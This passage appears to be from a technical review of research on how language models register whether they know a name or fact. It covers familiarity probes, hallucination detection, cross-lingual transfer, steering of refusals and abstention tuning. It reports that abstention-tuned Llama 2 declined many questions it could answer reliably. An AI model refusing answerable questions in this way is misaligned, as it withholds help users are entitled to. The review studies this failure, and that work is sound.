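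Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their KEEN scores stayed about the same. For 85 of these subjects, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. Gottesman and Geva then took the hidden states for the names from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. The hidden states still contained the information, but the later layers no longer expressed it. Calderon and colleagues draw a similar distinction between facts a model encodes and facts it can recall, and this result suggests that KEEN comes closer to measuring what is encoded.

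KEEN gives one number per name. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it could estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but not whether the model can name his military academy.

### Familiarity and truth

A signal that depends on the name can't distinguish true statements about a familiar person from false ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states generally have this limitation, because they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject.

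The researchers had LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much each model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

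The paper's example of an associated hallucination is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The corpus connects him with Chicago so often that the model gives the city as his birthplace. The paper makes a similar error when it lists "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs.

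| Signal | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

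All five signals detect unassociated hallucinations well. For associated ones, the two simplest signals are no better than guessing, and the probes are only moderately better. After being trained to decline, the LLaMA model declined 82% of new prompts that led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

When a model recalls something about a person, even something that doesn't answer the question, information specific to that person flows to the end of the prompt, and the hidden states there differ greatly from one person to the next. When the model recalls little, those hidden states mostly reflect the wording of the prompt and resemble each other, so a probe can recognise them as a group. The comparison is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues used the flow of information from the name to define the two kinds of hallucination. But they found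 the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states at the name, a test that their definition did not involve.

Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, are also most common for popular subjects, where a user might least expect them. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones, so associated hallucinations made up more than a quarter of the errors.

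This is a serious objection to using hidden states to detect lies or check facts, but a weaker one to using them to measure coverage. The training corpus contains a lot about Obama, so a high familiarity signal for his name is correct even when the model's answer about him is wrong. However, the signal doesn't show whether the corpus covers the particular fact.

None of these studies checked the signal against the model's training corpus. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by the model's answers, Gottesman and Geva trained their probe on the model's accuracy, and Cheang and colleagues used page views as a substitute for frequency. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on model knowledge in general for rarely examining what a model saw in training. A better test would use an open model with a searchable training corpus and compare names that never occur in it with names that occur five or fifty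 times.

### An obscure question about a famous person

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which street Marie Curie lived on as a student, and the answer isn't in its training data. The model has a lot of information about her, so the hidden state at the end of her name would activate the known-name direction. KEEN would give her a high score, and the score would be the same for a question about her birthplace, because the probe runs before there is a question.

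If the model works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar name then suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, and it starts a reply. The attention heads retrieve associations with her name, such as Paris, the Sorbonne and radium. The next step depends on whether the model strongly associates any street with her.

If no learned association points to a particular street in Paris, the model has to spread its probability across many plausible ones. A probe at the last token, or even the probability of the answer, would then probably detect the error. However, Paris has a street named after Pierre and Marie Curie, and a model that has learned that connection could give the street's name with high probability. This would be an associated hallucination, which the probability of the answer would not reveal.

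A signal based on the whole question would help. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one at the last tokens before the answer, using only questions that the model did not decline. Their best direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers did not test it separately on obscure questions about famous names.

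With Ellen Gleditsch, Curie's less famous colleague, the model could make the opposite error. Her name might be too unfamiliar to suppress the default of declining to answer, and the model might not give her birthplace even though the hidden state encodes it.

### Whether hidden states add to the model's own confidence

A probe is useful only if it reveals something that the model's output doesn't. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses. They took 50 questions, appended right and wrong answers to each, and averaged the difference between the resulting hidden states to get a direction. On *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about common misconceptions, choosing the answer furthest in this direction was right 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% for choosing the answer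 to which the model gave the highest probability. The gap was much smaller for judging single answers, where the two methods had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.58 respectively.

The comparison on *TruthfulQA* gives the hidden-state method an advantage, however, because that method learned from 50 labelled examples and the probability score used none. On questions about misconceptions, the most probable answer is often the popular false one, and 50 examples may be enough for the method to learn how true answers differ in style.

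Other 2026 results suggest that hidden states add less than this. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector that already used the output raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was at most 0.004 on a task about whether an identifier really exists, but the detector was already close to perfect without them.

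*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with baselines that used only features of the prompt, including the difficulty of its category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that this is to be expected because correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it, whereas some late hidden state has to encode the model's own decision whether to decline.

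A model's own hidden states may not predict its errors any better than another model's do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model. On standard tests, both worked about equally well. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Such overlap would be unsurprising for gaps in coverage. If two corpora both contain little about Gleditsch, her name should be unfamiliar to both models, and either model's hidden states would predict the other's errors.

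In some settings, though, probes add information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined only the half of the items on which each model was most confident. On a set of simple true and false statements, a standard probe did better than the model's confidence for all 15 models. On three other datasets, the typical gain in AUROC was between 0.01 and 0.12. The models were right on 74–83% of their confident answers there, so a probe had fewer errors to correct.

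*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions were designed to contain no clues that they were wrong. On short paths, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. But when models wrote answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. A probe that seems to reveal hidden knowledge may therefore be detecting a pattern in the text, such as wrong answers being longer.

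These comparisons concern correctness, which is harder to detect than familiarity. The evidence that the model has and uses an internal signal is much stronger in experiments that test name recognition more directly, such as the steering experiments with Gemma and Claude.

### Probes on data unlike their training set

To detect thin coverage in practice, a developer would have to use a probe on subjects and questions that were not in the probe's training examples. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data.

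The prediction-rejection ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the answers with the highest uncertainty scores are discarded first. A score of 1 means the answers were discarded in the best possible order, 0 means the order was no better than random, and a negative score means it was worse than random. The table shows the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short-answer questions. The last column uses only the probability the model gave to its own answer, without a probe.

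| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Top-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beats the simple probability only when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues tried 11 probe-based methods on short answers, and only one beat the probability on data from a different dataset, by 0.02 in a single setting. On long answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on the same dataset to at most 0.12 on a different one, although the probability was also useless on long answers.

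The size of the drop depends on the grading method. On short answers, the middle-layer probe kept 46–81% of its original performance when a language model judged answer quality, compared with 41–73% under an automatic consistency score. Stacey and colleagues also found that new probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states contained the information each time, but its relation to correctness had changed.

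Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *From Signals to Transfer*, which tested 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. Simple linear probes on raw hidden states were hard to beat on data like their training data, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to train them. They lost much of their advantage on other datasets, where more complex probes generally did even worse. More compact summaries of the model's activity, such as its ten highest next-token probabilities, transferred better to other datasets.

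Signals of familiarity may generalize more easily than signals of correctness. Ferrando and colleagues chose directions that worked for players, films, cities and songs, and the scores from KEEN probes trained on short questions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the accuracy of biographies. But neither study compared its signal with the probability of the model's answer, a baseline that most of the probes tested by Stacey and colleagues failed to beat.

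## Recognition of known and unknown in less-resourced languages

Ferrando and colleagues found their known-name and unknown-name directions with English prompts. Most other languages have much less training text, so even a person known to every speaker may appear only rarely in the corpus. The familiarity signal could become unreliable in these languages, or it could work as it does in English and mark more names as unfamiliar. Most of the evidence comes from Polish, which has less text than English but far more than the least-resourced languages.

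Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure but real ones, such as lower-league athletes or small villages, and 42 invented ones that follow the patterns of Polish names. For each name, Brzezinka asked the models one short question about who or what it was and requested a one-sentence answer.

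### Counting active neurons

The idea behind the test is that recalling facts about a familiar name might strongly activate a few neurons, while an unfamiliar name might weakly activate many. A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers that the fully connected part of a layer computes for each token. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …).

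The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, is the sum of the squared shares:

IPR = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one has all the activity, the shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the IPR is 1. If all four are equally active, each share is 1/4 and the IPR is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is one in the first case and four in the second.

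Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is 0 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. Both quantities measure activation dispersion, or how widely the activity spreads. They come from a single pass through the model at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. That token comes several places after the name, which reduces the effect of unusual spelling.

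A few neurons have very large values whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% before calculating the shares. In the smallest model, the best AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 depending on which of four caps was used, and the study's own cap gave the highest.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and model. A linear probe, which needs labelled examples, reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table gives the dispersion results for athletes, the only domain where Brzezinka also checked the models' answers.

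| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and the better measure. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search, 5% of the shuffles still scored above about 0.71. The real scores are well above that threshold, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The results also held up when Brzezinka chose the layer and measure using half of the names and tested them on the other half, where scores averaged 0.93 to 0.97.

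The scores are less informative about why the groups differ. Brzezinka reports either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a layer scores well whether famous names concentrate its activity or spread it out. The results therefore show that dispersion helps distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but not that recall always uses fewer neurons.

The comparison of famous with obscure names is the best evidence that the signal reflects familiarity, because every name in it is real and the result therefore can't come from detecting odd, made-up strings. Token count alone gives an AUROC of 0.52 in the two larger models, so name length explains little of their result, but it gives 0.69 in the two smaller models, which use a different tokenizer.

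The models should know almost nothing about either the obscure athletes or the invented names, so a pure measure of familiarity should score close to 0.5 at telling them apart, but dispersion scores 0.70 to 0.82. Some of the excess must come from the form of the invented names, although the models may also have a little information about the obscure athletes. Brzezinka treats these figures as an upper limit on how much the form of a name contributes to the main result.

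Dispersion only weakly separates obscure names from invented ones, which seriously limits its use for measuring coverage. If the pattern holds for other people, dispersion would easily distinguish Marie Curie from Ellen Gleditsch, but it would do poorly at distinguishing Gleditsch from the invented Sigrun Havelstrand.

The wording of a question can also affect the signal. A probe trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost perfectly on the other two groups, but some transfers between people and cities gave AUROCs as low as 0.64. The questions about people began with the Polish for "who is", and those about cities with the Polish for "what is". When Brzezinka asked about writers and cities with the same wording, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Transfer from cities to writers remained weaker, at 0.82 to 0.98.

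### Familiar names with false answers

The familiarity signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model, but that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of them. In a typical error, the model identified the athlete correctly but added a championship the athlete never won.

The strict count is harsh because all five sampled answers had to be correct, and an answer that reached the length limit could fail as incomplete. The lenient count allows incomplete answers and harmless omissions but still penalizes significant invented achievements. It also rises steeply with size, so the difference between familiarity and factual reliability doesn't depend on the strict rule.

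The familiarity test is much easier, however, because telling a national celebrity from an invented person requires very little information. A score near 1.00 also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the results don't show that familiarity stops improving at 1.5 billion parameters. In the Arabic and English tests by Aijaz and colleagues, probes did slightly worse on larger models.

Dispersion did not reliably distinguish famous athletes whom a model described correctly from those it described wrongly. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, the AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.78, which is close to what a search over many layers can produce by chance. Brzezinka contrasts this with semantic entropy, a measure of how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning, which detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. But the semantic entropy test included the obscure and invented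 athletes, about whom the models are nearly always wrong, so recognising unfamiliar names would have been enough to produce a good score.

Of the Bielik models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the same questions, refused in all five samples for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

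### Popularity and Polish training text

A test with only famous and invented names can't show whether the signal is graded. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) therefore uses 1,200 real Polish names from the same four domains, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and adds 240 invented ones. The study covers twelve models from four families. Bielik's training has focused on Polish from the start, PLLuM's developers further trained existing models on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special focus on Polish.

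For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular names from the invented ones, then used the probe's score to measure familiarity. The table shows the Spearman correlation between this score and page views among real names. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if more popular names always score higher and about 0 if the score is unrelated to popularity.

| Family | Models | Probe | Dispersion |
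|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The probe's score correlates moderately with popularity in the models with extra Polish training and hardly at all in the others. Model size can't explain this difference, since the smallest Bielik model has a correlation of 0.35 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 0.11. The gap is smaller for dispersion, and one PLLuM model has no correlation on that measure.

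Twelve models from four families are a small sample, because models in the same family share much of their training. Comparing the same model before and after further training is more useful. With further training on Polish text, the probe's correlation rose from 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo to 0.28 for the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 for its PLLuM version. This is fairly direct evidence that more text in a language makes the signal more sensitive to how well known its subjects are. PLLuM's developers also tuned their models to follow instructions, so the extra Polish text may not account for the whole rise.

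Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could still separate real from invented names, with probe AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each family. But a simple classifier using only letter sequences from the names reached 0.79. A score that separates real names from invented ones but barely differs between celebrities and people whose pages are rarely read may largely reflect how natural a name looks. A high AUROC on invented names is therefore weak evidence that Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are familiar with Polish subjects.

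The models' answers fit this interpretation. Bielik-11B was right in 6% of its answers about the least viewed tenth of names and 68% of those about the most viewed tenth. Qwen3-14B reached only 16% for the most viewed tenth. For Bielik-11B, the familiarity score helped predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and domain (p = 0.013). This matters because page views count recent readers, which is a crude substitute for counting documents in a training corpus.

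### Steering refusals

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that refused questions, so Brzezinka used it to test whether changing the familiarity signal changes refusals. The experiment used the earlier set of athletes. Subtracting the average hidden state for obscure and invented names from the average for famous ones, in layer 30, gives a direction d. While the model wrote its answer, Brzezinka changed the layer's hidden state h at every token:

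new h = h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, 3,840 is how many numbers it contains, and d has length 1. A positive α makes a name seem more familiar and a negative α makes it seem less so.

The model refused 24% of questions about famous athletes without steering and all of them with α at −24. For obscure and invented athletes, setting α to +8 cut the refusal rate from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead.

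These changes are smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues made, which were about twice as long as the hidden state. Here the hidden state has a length of about √3840, or 62, so an α of −24 adds a vector about 39% as long, and an α of +8 adds one about 13% as long. However, Brzezinka added the vector at every token, including those of the answer. The result shows that the direction can control refusals, but the model's own signal at the end of the question may have a weaker effect.

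The controls leave some doubt about what the direction represents. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish, but they are a poor comparison because they destroyed the text at high doses. Brzezinka also calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it, and the direction may combine fame with the form of invented names.

Refusals depend on more than familiarity. On the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. It appears to have a general tendency to refuse requests to describe people.

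### Transfer between languages

If the familiarity signal takes the same form in every language, developers could train a probe on English, where labelled examples are plentiful, and use it in other languages. Brzezinka tested a limited version of this by replacing the Polish question wording with "Who is" or "What is" and leaving the Polish name unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their AUROC in the other. When the probes were also tested on names that were not in their training data, the Bielik models kept 98–100% and the Gemma-4 models 74–93%. However, the name, which is the most informative part of the question, was the same in both languages.

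Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, translated whole questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Their main test used pairs such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", where the second question assumes something false. They trained a separate linear probe for each language and layer of several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

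Transfer between languages was poor in the early layers, best in the middle or upper-middle ones, and worse again near the end. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model first processes a question in its own language, then converts it to a form that languages share, and then returns to the original language to write the answer. Even in the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English but 79% accurate on Khmer.

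The differences between languages turned out to be largely linear. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the hidden states of true and false statements from eight languages, each language formed its own cluster, but the true and false statements lay apart in roughly the same direction in every cluster. This suggests a simple correction, called mean shifting. To use an English probe on a Khmer question, they add the difference between the average English and Khmer hidden states:

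shifted state = Khmer state + (English average − Khmer average).

In a smaller test with English, Thai and Chinese, this raised average accuracy from 53% to 76% in the fourth layer, but only from 85% to 87% in the seventeenth, where the languages were already close together.

A more flexible method, linear projection, finds the matrix W that best converts Khmer hidden states to the English states for the same questions. This nearly closed the gap between a probe's accuracy in the language it was trained on and its accuracy in others. Xiao and colleagues call both methods training-free because neither the model nor the probe needs retraining, although fitting W requires a few hundred translated questions.

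In Qwen2.5-14B, the best combinations of probe and projection were 88.3% accurate for Thai, 88.6% for Malay, 88.2% for Khmer and 86.6% for Lao. The Malay probe worked best for Khmer, and the Thai probe worked best for Lao. These figures are probably a little optimistic because they are the best of many combinations of language and layer.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, got much worse results from probes trained on English. They asked four models for capitals and other simple facts in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained probes to predict whether the answers were right. On capitals, probes trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English but only about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

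The two studies may be compatible. Datta and colleagues measured the last layer, where Xiao and colleagues also found that languages move apart, and did not align the languages first. Datta and colleagues also predicted whether an answer was correct, and such predictions transfer less well than predictions of familiarity, even within English.

With training examples in the target language, the classifiers' performance fell less than the accuracy of the models' answers. On questions about capitals, accuracy fell by about two-thirds from English to Bengali or Urdu, while another version of the classifier lost only 6% and 11% of its AUROC. These percentages understate the classifier's decline, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. An 11% loss from 0.79 takes it to about 0.70, almost a third of the way to guessing.

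### Languages with very little text

Khmer and Lao have far less text than Polish, but Xiao and colleagues tested models in these two languages only on false assumptions. A model can detect the false assumption that Google released ChatGPT only if it has learned something about ChatGPT, so this is closer to a test of knowledge than of missing coverage. Their test with invented names covered English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Probes were 93–97% accurate on that test, but it did not include a separate group of obscure real names.

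The closest study of a language with very little text is on Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) trained a detector on the hidden states of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B to separate correct from false answers. Its AUROC was about 0.98 in English, 0.95 to 0.96 in French, 0.86 to 0.89 in Bengali and 0.73 to 0.79 in Amharic. The signal is much weaker in Amharic than in English, but still above the chance level of 0.5.

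However, Alvi and colleagues gave the models finished answers to judge, which is a different task from recognising a name. In one of their two datasets, the false answers came from a small language model and the correct ones from a reference list, so the detector may partly have learned to distinguish the two sources. The questions and answers are also machine translations from English and contain little about subjects that matter to Amharic speakers.

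No published study appears to have tested models on famous, obscure and invented names in a language with as little text as Amharic, Khmer or Yorùbá. Such a test would have to separate a model's ignorance of a subject from its difficulty with the language. Both problems appear in *NaijaFacts*, in which Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for official statistics, such as fertility rates, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, the models were right about half the time for the United Kingdom and the United States but only 20% of the time for Nigeria. In Yorùbá, these figures fell to about 27% and 11%.

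The low score for Nigeria in English suggests that the models never learned many of the facts. The drop in the other two countries' scores shows that, when the question is in Yorùbá, models also fail to use facts they have. Letting them answer in English when asked about Nigeria in Yorùbá raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a model that fails on these questions doesn't know the facts, but the model may also have misunderstood the question.

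If a familiarity test suggests that a model doesn't recognise a name written in Amharic script, the training corpus may contain little about the person, or the model may not connect that spelling with what it learned from English text. Researchers could distinguish these cases by also testing the name in Latin script. If the model recognises only the Latin spelling, the corpus probably covers the person, but the model has trouble recognising them in Amharic.

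## Whether models act on the limits of their knowledge

A familiarity signal matters to users only if it changes what a model writes. A model asked for everything it can recall about Ellen Gleditsch should give the few facts it has and then stop. It should decline when asked about Sigrun Havelstrand, an invented person. A model might do one and not the other, because stopping requires it to detect that it has no more facts to recall, while declining requires it to detect that it has none at all.

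### Recalling every entry in a diary

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested stopping with the diaries of invented people. They generated one to eight entries per person. Each entry had a heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and one to eight randomly chosen lines, such as "Weather: Sunny" or "Mood: Sad". Each entry was a separate training document, so none showed how many entries Tom had written.

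The researchers fine-tuned existing models on all the diaries. For 90% of the diarists, the training data also included an instruction such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order", together with the full answer. They held back the instructions for the other 10% of diarists for validation and testing, so the models saw those people's entries only one at a time. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no extra entries or mistakes.

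The experiments tested three families of models with up to about 3 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. With 8,000 diarists, the small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while the larger ones learned to recall the right number. Flan-T5 models of every size recalled a seemingly random number with 8,000 diarists, and the larger ones improved only with 32,000.

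Adding diarists gave the models more example answers to learn from, but also more text to memorise. The smallest OPT model, with 7 million parameters, did best with 4,000 diarists and got worse with more, while the 125-million-parameter model kept improving up to 64,000. Accuracy did not fall when a diarist had more entries, so the errors do not seem to come from small mistakes accumulating over a long answer.

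Prato and colleagues trained a second group of models with all of a person's entries merged into one document, to test whether the first group had failed to memorise the diaries. The second group only had to reproduce one memorised text and stop where it ended. All of them did better than the same models trained on separate entries, and every Flan-T5 model was nearly perfect. Flan-T5 could therefore memorise the contents, and its difficulty was in collecting entries from separate documents and stopping after the last one.

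The researchers also trained one small model from each family, starting from random weights instead of an existing model's. The table shows the share of correct answers with 32,000 diarists.

| Model | Existing model | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5 Small | 13.1% | 12.1% |

A model that reproduced every entry perfectly but picked the number of entries at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Both Flan-T5 results are very close to that. The OPT model reached 82% without any earlier training, so a model can learn where to stop from the diaries and example answers alone.

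### A count or a cue to stop

Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about each diarist. A simpler explanation is that the model tries to recall the next entry each time it finishes one and ends the answer when it finds nothing, which would not require an estimate of the total. With 32,000 diarists, it had 28,800 example answers from which to learn to do this.

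However, the example answers can't have taught the model where to stop for a new person. The number of entries was random, so the model could learn that Tom wrote three only from his three separate entries, not from his name or anyone else's diary. Even if the simpler explanation is right, the model must somehow register that its training data contained no fourth entry, which is a limit of coverage, though in a very small and tidy corpus.

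The two explanations differ in when the information becomes available. If the model has an estimate of the total, it should be able to state the number before it recalls any entries, or a probe should be able to read the number from the hidden state at the end of the question. Prato and colleagues ran neither test, but they did give OPT and Pythia models partly written answers to continue. When the answer contained the first entry and then the third, the models went on to the fourth and did not return to the second, which fits a step-by-step search. When it contained the last entry and then the first, they continued with the second and third but eventually skipped some entries, including the last. A model that only checked for a next entry should have written the last one again, so the earlier text seems to matter too, unless the strange order confused the models.

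It is also easier for a model to stop at the right point when recalling diaries than when recalling facts about a real person. The diary entries are numbered, so the next one to recall is always clear, while the facts about Gleditsch have no fixed order and no obvious last item. The models also trained on the same diaries many times, to the point of overfitting, whereas a rare fact may appear only once or twice in a huge corpus. Prato and colleagues suggest a better test, mixing the diaries into the original training data of a much larger model and teaching the recall task later, but they lacked the computing power to run it.

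### Training a model to decline

Models usually need deliberate training to decline questions they can't answer, and the standard method is abstention tuning. The Classical Chinese base model rarely used phrases admitting ignorance where they were needed, and the instruction-tuned Bielik models almost never declined questions about invented Polish athletes.

A developer has the model attempt a large set of questions whose answers are known. The developer keeps the correct answers for the questions the model got right, replaces the model's wrong answers with "I don't know", and then trains the model on the whole edited set. If the model named the wrong town as Gleditsch's birthplace, it would be trained to reply "I don't know" to that question.

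This training is supposed to teach the model to link an internal signal it already has to the words of a refusal, without adding any facts about Gleditsch. The model should then also decline questions that were not in the training set. The steering experiments with Gemma suggest that such a link is possible, since a direction found in the base model also controlled refusals in the instruction-tuned model.

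Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied the method to Llama 2 7B using trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. By this standard, the model knew 45% of the test questions. The table compares three ways of getting the model to decline to answer. The last column is the sum of the first two.

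| Method | Answered correctly | Declined, not known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Abstention tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Tuning plus preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

Abstention tuning made the model decline many more of the questions it couldn't reliably answer, but the model also lost almost a quarter of its correct answers. It declined some questions that it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. These made up 19.2% of all the questions and more than two-fifths of those it could reliably answer. Preference training reduced this problem. It trains the model to favour the better of two replies to the same question, so the model also learns that "I don't know" is the worse reply when it can answer correctly.

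The labels need to come from the model being trained. When Cheng, Sun and colleagues tuned Llama 2 with labels based on what other models could answer, the total fell to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and 61.9% with Baichuan's. This suggests the model normally learns something about its own knowledge and not just which questions look difficult. However, the other models' labels also included more refusals, which would make any model decline to answer more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-knowledge.

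Invented subjects were much easier. The ALCUNA benchmark creates artificial entities by altering the attributes of real ones. The model declined to answer 92% of questions about these entities with only an instruction in the prompt, and 98% after tuning. A high refusal rate on invented names like Havelstrand's therefore does not reliably predict how a model will treat obscure but real people.

### Questions near the boundary

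Sorting questions by a single answer puts some of them in the wrong group. A model may guess Gleditsch's nationality correctly from her name, or give her birthplace correctly but in a form that the grader rejects. Training on the resulting labels teaches the model to answer one question and decline another even though its hidden states for the two are almost the same.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, measured this problem with a probe. They asked Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B 10,000 trivia questions, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each question, and trained the probe to predict whether the answer would be correct. If x is the hidden state, w the probe's weights and b a constant, the signed distance from the probe's boundary is

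d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖.

A positive d predicts a correct answer, and a negative d predicts a wrong one. If w is (3, 4), its length is 5. With b at −5, a hidden state of (3, 1) has a d of (9 + 4 − 5) / 5 = 1.6, well inside the side that predicts a correct answer. A hidden state of (1, 0.6) has a d of only 0.08, so a tiny change in the state could reverse the prediction.

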